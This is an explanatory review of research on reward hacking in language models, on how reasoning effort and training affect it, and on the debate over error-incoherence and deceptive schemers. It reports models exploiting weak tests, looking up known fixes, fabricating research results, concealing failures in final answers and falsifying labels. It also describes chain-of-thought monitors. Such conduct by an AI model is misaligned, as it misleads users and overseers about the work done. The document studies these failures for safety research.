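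If effort made no difference and each model were equally likely to move either way, all six would move upwards only one time in 64. But the models all faced the same eight settings, so their results are not independent, and a different choice of settings might have given a different average. The budgets are also limits, not measured lengths. Kraishan's tests showed that a Claude model may use little of a larger limit, so the Claude models here may have reasoned only a little longer at high effort.

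The researchers also ran the two Claude models with no reasoning, and both hacked at their highest or joint-highest rate. A little reasoning therefore seems to have reduced hacking in these models, and more reasoning then brought some of it back. Both predictions could be right for different amounts of reasoning. A little reasoning might be enough to stop an impulsive hack, while more allows a planned one. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the models may instead treat having no reasoning as a different kind of situation. Each curve has only three points, which is too few to show how much reasoning produces the least hacking.

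The effect of effort also varied a lot around the average. Every model had at least one setting where more effort reduced hacking. In the sales setting, the Claude models hacked less at high effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hacked more.

A different kind of test showed some benefit from more effort. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had models play simple games on a text grid. In Boat Race, an agent is supposed to travel around a circuit and earns points for stepping onto arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini instead repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow to collect points. Its hidden score for doing the intended task, out of a maximum of about 45, was 12.7 at medium effort and 21.2 at high effort. Çağatan and Zhao treat these scores as similar and conclude that the exploit does not come from too little reasoning, but the gain runs in the opposite direction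 to the averages above.

The prompts didn't state the game's purpose, so a low score may partly reflect confusion. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.1 without that information and 22.0 when told to complete laps. The thinking version of the same model scored 48.4 without being told, apparently because it worked out the purpose of the track. But the thinking version did not do better in a game about watering tomatoes, where its visible score was twice its hidden score. The instruct version's visible and hidden scores in that game were identical.

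### Finding the hack

Some of the increase in reward hacking at higher reasoning effort could come from greater ability rather than greater willingness, since longer reasoning may help a model notice a weakness and exploit it.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) show that noticing a chance to hack can be an obstacle to hacking. They gave models text games and a mock file system with the solution hidden in it. Three models played Wordle ten times in a row with memory of earlier games. They often needed several games before they first used the hidden file, but after that they almost always used it again. This may be simply because they now knew where the file was, or because some runs were more prone to hacking from the start. The experiment also counts any reading of the hidden file as a hack, so a model that explores more may be counted as hacking more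 often without meaning to cheat.

Ability explains less in the eight settings, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues designed them so that most hacks take little skill. For example, the model can record an invalid sale with a single command, and it has the emails describing the possible sales from the start. In that setting, hacking fell among the Claude models and rose in o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely because their willingness changed. Ability could matter more in the programming settings, where the model has to write code that passes an incorrect test as well as the correct ones.

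Roth and colleagues found that hacking increased with the difficulty of the honest task for most models and games. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and made two other puzzles harder by adding disks or shuffling the pieces more. The result makes sense if a model weighs its options, because a shortcut is worth more by comparison when the honest route is harder, and on an impossible task further honest reasoning cannot raise the score at all.

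### What reasoning training changed

Reasoning training had a larger effect on reward hacking than reasoning effort did. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, the developers had trained the first model with reinforcement learning to produce the second. The hacking rate rose by 32% for the Olmo 3 pair, by 56% from DeepSeek V3 to R1, and by more for the Mistral and Qwen pairs, up to 170%. These increases are relative, so a 32% increase would raise a rate of 10% to 13.2%. The average increase was 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding settings. All these models had trained on mathematics and programming problems, where they may have learned to exploit weak tests.

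Some of this increase also reflects greater ability. Before the training, the models had trouble making progress in more complicated settings, such as data entry, and a model that can't complete a task is also unable to fake completing it. After the training, the models more often pointed out facts relevant to a hack, for example that an entry could pass the check even if the task description was missing. The researchers could not establish whether the earlier models had missed these facts or just hadn't mentioned them.

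Only the effect of reasoning effort is directly relevant to when to stop a model that is already trained. The Claude models hacked at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot of it, which suggests that cutting reasoning short might not reduce hacking at all. A developer who read the 170% as an effect of longer reasoning might cut the reasoning short and expect hacking to fall by a similar amount.

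The two effects are also hard to separate within the pairs. In three of them, only the second model reasons at length, so the increase reflects both newly learned behaviors and the effect of reasoning itself. Both Olmo models reason, which makes that pair a better test of training alone. But the first Olmo model was trained on reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 and may have acquired some of their behaviors, so 32% could be an underestimate.

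Training on a flawed reward doesn't always produce much hacking. In small reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measured the gap between the scores from a weak checker and a secure one. The gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of it came from honest but buggy solutions that the weak checker accepted. But when Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on their games, the visible score rose while the hidden one did not improve and sometimes fell. They blame a lack of exploration, because the models settled on the first strategy that earned points. That may explain why the studies differ, if the flawed strategy was easier to find in the games than in the programming problems.

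Training can also reduce reward hacking at a fixed level of effort. OpenAI gave two models extremely difficult hacking challenges and planted an easier route to the answer in a system that was out of bounds. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, whose training penalized cheating in other tasks, never did, and it solved 1.3% of the challenges legitimately. In its reasoning, Astra often considered whether the challenge was intentionally impossible, so it may have held back partly because it suspected a test.

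### When the score includes the hacks

More recent models can look up the answers to some programming tests. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain studied tests built from real bugs that programmers had later fixed. An agent with internet access can find the published fix, and sometimes the project's own history contains it. Jain ran the tests once with access to these sources and once without it. The table shows how many points each model lost on SWE-bench Multilingual without that access.

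| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.9 | – | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 3.5 | 3.8 | – |

The loss tends to be greatest at the top effort settings, but it doesn't rise steadily. For Opus 4.8 and 4.7, it falls before it rises, much as hacking did in the older Claude models. The smaller differences could easily be noise.

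The loss is only a rough measure of hacking. Sealing the internet also prevents legitimate uses, such as reading documentation, so the loss would overstate hacking. It can also understate hacking, because an agent may look up a fix it could have found by itself. On another test, SWE-bench Pro, a model that audited the transcripts judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes at max effort. Sealing the sources lowered its score only from 87.1% to 73.0%, so it could evidently have solved most of those problems honestly. The table also can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of the extra steps coding agents take at higher effort.

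Access to existing fixes also inflates the measured accuracy gain from extra effort. Between high and max effort, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose by 8.1 points with the sources open and by 2.8 points with them sealed, so about two thirds of the apparent benefit disappeared when the agent could no longer look up fixes. GPT-5.5 gained 2.5 points between medium and extra-high effort with the sources open, and 0.2 with them sealed. A developer who uses the open scores to set the stopping point will therefore let the model run too long.

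OpenAI suspects a similar link between effort and cheating in its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, although the absolute rates were low. In one case, Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when the script had only been given the expected answer. Such behavior was more common than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI thinks this may be partly because Sol is more persistent at the highest effort settings, which its staff use widely, but it does not report measuring this effect.

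### What a reader of the reasoning notices

Longer written reasoning generally made misconduct easier to detect in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, as it later did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking read the reasoning and infer how the model had behaved, then scored this monitor on both catching misconduct and clearing innocent cases. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those given only actions and final answers. On a set of moral questions, the monitor did worse with Sol than with GPT-5.5, but Sol's reasoning was shorter, and the gap narrowed substantially when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. The tests covered several kinds of misconduct besides reward hacking, and length was not the only factor that affected detection. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Sol's reasoning often included plans to disclose a failure that its final answer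 then concealed.

### Permission to give up

A model facing an impossible task can score only by hacking, unless it has another acceptable way to finish. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provided one in the data-entry and programming settings by telling models to skip a task they couldn't do or to end the session without submitting code. Hacking fell sharply in the OpenAI and xAI models but stayed level or rose slightly in the others. The instruction worked best in data entry, where it lowered the hacking rate to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model.

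They also tried forbidding the specific hack in each setting, for example by telling the model to share the rating link no matter how the conversation went. This reduced hacking in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely hacked to begin with. Hacking fell almost to zero in the sales setting, but much less in programming. The original sales prompt had made the quota the model's top priority and told it only to "avoid" discounts above 10%, whereas the stricter prompt banned them. Some of the original hacking may therefore have come from models treating the discount limit as flexible.

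Roth and colleagues likewise found that forbidding hacking reduced it in all five models they tested without eliminating it. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning had little effect, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under that pressure.

Outside an experiment, developers can explicitly forbid only the hacks they foresee. Some instructions can also make misconduct worse. Jain found that agents attempted more hacks when told to keep working without stopping, and OpenAI noticed that Sol's misconduct could be more pronounced when its instructions emphasized persistence.

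## Whether longer reasoning makes failures erratic or systematic

In Roth and colleagues' Wordle games, a model that had once opened the hidden file almost always opened it again. Other failures are erratic, appearing in some runs of a task but not in others. A developer who runs a task twice and compares the results may catch an erratic failure, but a systematic one will probably look the same both times. Error-incoherence measures how much of a model's error is erratic.

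### Thirty answers to one question

Suppose a model answers the same four-option question 30 times. Write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure its error as the sum of squared differences from the correct answer. A right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one an error of 2. The average error over the 30 answers splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

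Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and that average. Then

error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Here are two invented models:

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely wrong, erratic | 27 | 1 on each of three options | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.20 | 93% |
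| Often wrong, systematic | 3 | 27 on one option | 1.620 | 0.180 | 1.80 | 10% |

The two models vary by almost the same amount from run to run. Their scores differ because the second has far more bias.

For answers of this kind, the definition simplifies to

error-incoherence = 1 − q × (1 + r) ÷ 2

where q is the share of answers that are wrong and r is the chance that two wrong answers picked at random match. Error-incoherence therefore falls when a model is wrong more often, and also when its wrong answers agree more. For a whole set of questions, researchers average the bias² and the variance over the questions before dividing.

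### Longer runs, less consistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured error-incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025. They used science and general-knowledge questions, 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench, and questionnaires on topics such as accepting shutdown. They collected 30 samples per question or task. On the multiple-choice tests, they collected three answers with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance reflects changes in the prompt. They also trained tiny networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step.

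In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the number of reasoning tokens, actions or steps. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every sample, though the researchers picked this example for its unusually high variance. On the multiple-choice questions, bias also grew with reasoning length, but variance grew faster, so bias made up a smaller share of the total error.

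Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for it, the researchers split the samples for each question at the median length and compared the two halves. Accuracy was about the same in both, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They found the same when comparing SWE-bench runs with more actions to runs with fewer.

On the science questions, larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, whereas naturally longer runs had higher error-incoherence. The drop from larger budgets was much smaller than the gap between naturally short and naturally long runs.

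Both results can be true of the same model, as this invented case shows. It has two questions, each with one tempting wrong answer.

| Budget | Runs | Question 1 right | Question 2 right | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Shorter half | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Small | Longer half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Small | All | 75% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Large | Shorter half | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Large | Longer half | 100% | 50% | 50% |
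| Large | All | 100% | 25% | 25% |

In its shorter runs, the model goes with its first impression, which is right for one question and wrong for the other, while in its longer runs it wavers. With the small budget, the shorter and longer halves of the runs are both 50% accurate, but only the longer half is erratic. The larger budget lets the wavering runs on question 1 recover, so accuracy rises and error-incoherence falls overall, even though the longer runs are still the erratic ones.

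Hägele and colleagues likewise suspect that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct errors. But when they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait", they found no clear link with error-incoherence on the science questions. On the general-knowledge questions, error-incoherence was higher when Qwen3 wrote "Wait" more often.

As with accuracy, comparing runs on the same question can't show that length is the cause, because a run may be long because the model has already gone wrong. Some questions may also allow only one plausible answer after a few lines of argument but several after many pages, regardless of the model.

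### The argument for accidents

From these results, *The Hot Mess of AI* draws a prediction about more capable systems. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The longer a model reasons and acts, the more of its error is erratic.
2. More capable models will take on harder tasks, which need more reasoning and more actions.
3. Making models larger does not reliably remove the inconsistency.
4. Erratic errors look like accidents, while consistent errors look like the pursuit of a wrong goal.
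5. Future failures will therefore look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes relatively more important, because a model can still consistently pursue a bad goal that its training rewarded.

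### Do errors really scatter?

Some later studies seem to contradict the first step. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, kept each model's weights fixed and turned its reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, covering 74,944 samples, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, looked at questions where the most common of 20 answers was wrong. The wrong answers were often concentrated on a single option, more so in larger models and in reasoning models.

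These studies measure r in the formula above, while error-incoherence also depends on q. Suppose reasoning lowers the share of wrong answers from 60% to 40% and raises the chance that two of them match from 50% to 80%. Error-incoherence then rises from 55% to 64%, even though the remaining errors match more often. Althoubi also compared reasoning off with reasoning on, which provides little evidence about how long chains compare with short ones. The results are compatible, but high error-incoherence can't be taken as a sign that a model's mistakes are scattered, because the model may be alternating between the right answer and one common wrong answer.

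*MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, gave models two versions of the documents behind each question. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to err on the second version if it had erred on the first, and a Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely. *MortarBench* concludes that most errors come from false beliefs and few from chance. But random errors can also produce ratios like these if some questions are harder than others. A model with a 2% chance of error on 90% of the questions and a 60% chance on the rest would have a ratio of about 10.

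Studies of agents provide more support for the first step. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared tasks that a model always fails with tasks it sometimes solves, across 11 model families. On the tasks a model sometimes solves, runs drifted gradually away from the sequence of tool calls that usually worked. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that the leading models become more variable on long tasks than weaker ones do. The difference is partly arithmetic, since a model that nearly always fails has little room to vary.

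### Longer tasks and larger models

The prediction assumes that long tasks will disrupt future models as much as they disrupt current ones. Hägele and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this. They grouped general-knowledge questions by how long one Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made less erratic errors on the easier groups, and error-incoherence rose with size only on the hardest. If today's hard tasks are easy for future models, the same number of tokens may produce more consistent results. The prediction would then depend on people continuing to give models tasks near the limit of their ability, which seems likely.

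*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on all but one benchmark, newer models solve the tasks within their reach more reliably across repeated runs. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently, and that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy.

The evidence on size is mixed. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of the experiments. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replies that it clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings. One is the experiment with tiny networks. The other is a survey in which five people ranked animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by how coherently they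 behave. The third, which used actual language models, gave mixed results. This evidence fits well with Sohl-Dickstein's more cautious statement that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent.

Models of similar ability can also differ greatly in consistency. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested several recent models five times on each of a set of programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%, but Opus's scores varied more between attempts at the same task, with an average standard deviation of 13.6 points, compared with 7.3 for Astra.

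### When consistent errors are not goals

The weakest step is equating consistent errors with the pursuit of a wrong goal. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times most likely has a false belief about chemistry. Hägele and colleagues say they believe their tasks involved no meaningful flaw in the training objective. Their exam questions and programming tasks therefore mostly compare consistent mistakes with inconsistent ones, and neither kind is much evidence of a model's goals. The questionnaires are more relevant to goals, but they record only what a model says about itself.

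Inconsistent behaviour can also serve a goal. A good poker player bluffs at random, so they would score as highly incoherent on any measure that treats one move as correct.

RobertM objects that the measure ignores how much harm a model does. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 99.9%, and RobertM asks why that should reassure anyone that it won't pursue goals against human interests. A broken program that always prints the same answer is perfectly coherent by this measure. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken program but thinks the first model would be much better to have, since any unintended goal it pursued would probably change between runs and over time.

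That reply is reasonable when the total error is fixed, but the ratio can mislead when the total changes. If bias² rises from 0.01 to 0.02 while variance rises from 0.01 to 0.08, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80% even though the systematic part of the error has doubled. The ratio can also rise while a model becomes safer, if bias falls faster than variance. A developer deciding how long a model should reason needs to know bias² and variance as well as the ratio.

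The measure also groups together failures that need different fixes. An agent may delete a file because it lost track of an instruction it read 50,000 tokens earlier, or because it never checked what the file contained. Either failure might occur in only some runs and so count as variance, but repeating the instruction would help only with the first.

### A model that deceives on purpose

RobertM's most serious safety objection is that *The Hot Mess of AI* more or less assumes away deceptive schemers, models that behave well under observation while working towards a hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, arguing that a schemer's failures count as bias because it consistently achieves an outcome that nobody wanted.

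A schemer's harmful actions would count as bias if the experiment included the situations in which it takes them. If the schemer behaved well in every test, all its measured errors would be ordinary mistakes, and its error-incoherence would be high if those mistakes were erratic.

Rare sabotage would look erratic even if a test caught it. If a model sabotages a task in 1 of 30 runs, always in the same way, the formula gives an error-incoherence of 97%. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, which would give an error-incoherence of 99.8% for that behaviour alone. The score would be the same whether the model falsified the labels through confusion or chose carefully when to do it, so researchers would have to look for what the 17 runs had in common to tell which it was.

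### What the researchers changed

Replying to RobertM's post, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the accompanying blog post, which he called sloppy, but defended the paper.

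The original post called the results "evidence" about future failures, while the revised post calls them "a piece of evidence". The revision also specifies that the measure concerns errors and that the method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can reveal about hidden objectives. The abstract of the conference version still suggests a future in which AIs sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. The experiments only weakly support that prediction, because they show a pattern in mistakes on tests where a misaligned goal had little chance to appear.

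### Running it again

More practically, the distinction helps in deciding how to use the next 10,000 tokens. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers per science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change. Averaging ten answers would cut the erratic model's error in the first table from 0.20 to about 0.03, but the systematic model's only from 1.80 to 1.64.

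A majority vote makes the contrast sharper. The table shows how often the vote is correct when a model sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes one particular wrong answer.

| Right in a single run | 5 votes | 15 votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 15% |

With more than two answers in play, the outcome depends on what Shen and Yao call the truth margin:

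truth margin = p − κ × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of right answers and κ is the share of the wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and its errors spread evenly over three options, the margin between the right answer and the most popular wrong one is +0.2, and voting over enough samples will almost certainly pick the right answer. If all its errors fall on one option, the margin is −0.2, and more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Drawing more samples from the same model never changes the sign of the margin. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting over 64 samples made small models less accurate on most of the problems in a hard science test. Two methods of spotting those problems in advance with little compute did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

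Stronger models can still benefit from voting. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) sampled five answers to each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Voting raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%, correcting 18 of its roughly 28 errors and introducing none. Nearly two thirds of its errors were therefore erratic enough for four more samples to fix, although Ku describes the leading models' errors as deterministic.

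Asking the model to choose between its own answers works badly. When Qwen3-8B's answer partway through its reasoning differed from its final one, Shen and Yao had it compare the two. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time, and on one set of questions it never chose the earlier answer when only that one was right. A developer who wants to protect against harmful overthinking therefore needs an outside check or a fresh run.

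Another model may not share the first one's systematic errors. When Qwen3-8B's early and final answers disagreed, Shen and Yao asked three other models to solve the question independently. On one set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, this panel was right 54% of the time, compared with 19% for three new samples from Qwen3-8B. But the panel included much larger models, so their greater ability may explain part of the gain. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that a second model can improve a weaker one's answers, but did not show that this works better than using the more accurate model alone.

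Resampling can reduce harm in the same way. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer in 5% of runs on every request, and another always gives a harmful answer to 5% of requests and never to the rest. Acting only on the majority of three runs lowers the first model's harm rate to 0.7% and leaves the second's at 5%. The benefit disappears if the user can see every run or keep trying. Someone who sends the first model the same request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, while repeating a request to the second model doesn't change whether its answer is harmful.

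For an agent, the comparison has to come before the action, because a second run can't restore a deleted database. A developer can sample several plans and act only if they agree, or run several attempts in copies of the environment and test the results. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which gave each model five attempts per task, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 36, but Astra earned it every time on 15 tasks and Opus on only 9. Opus is therefore the better choice for someone who can check several attempts, and Astra for someone who gets only one.
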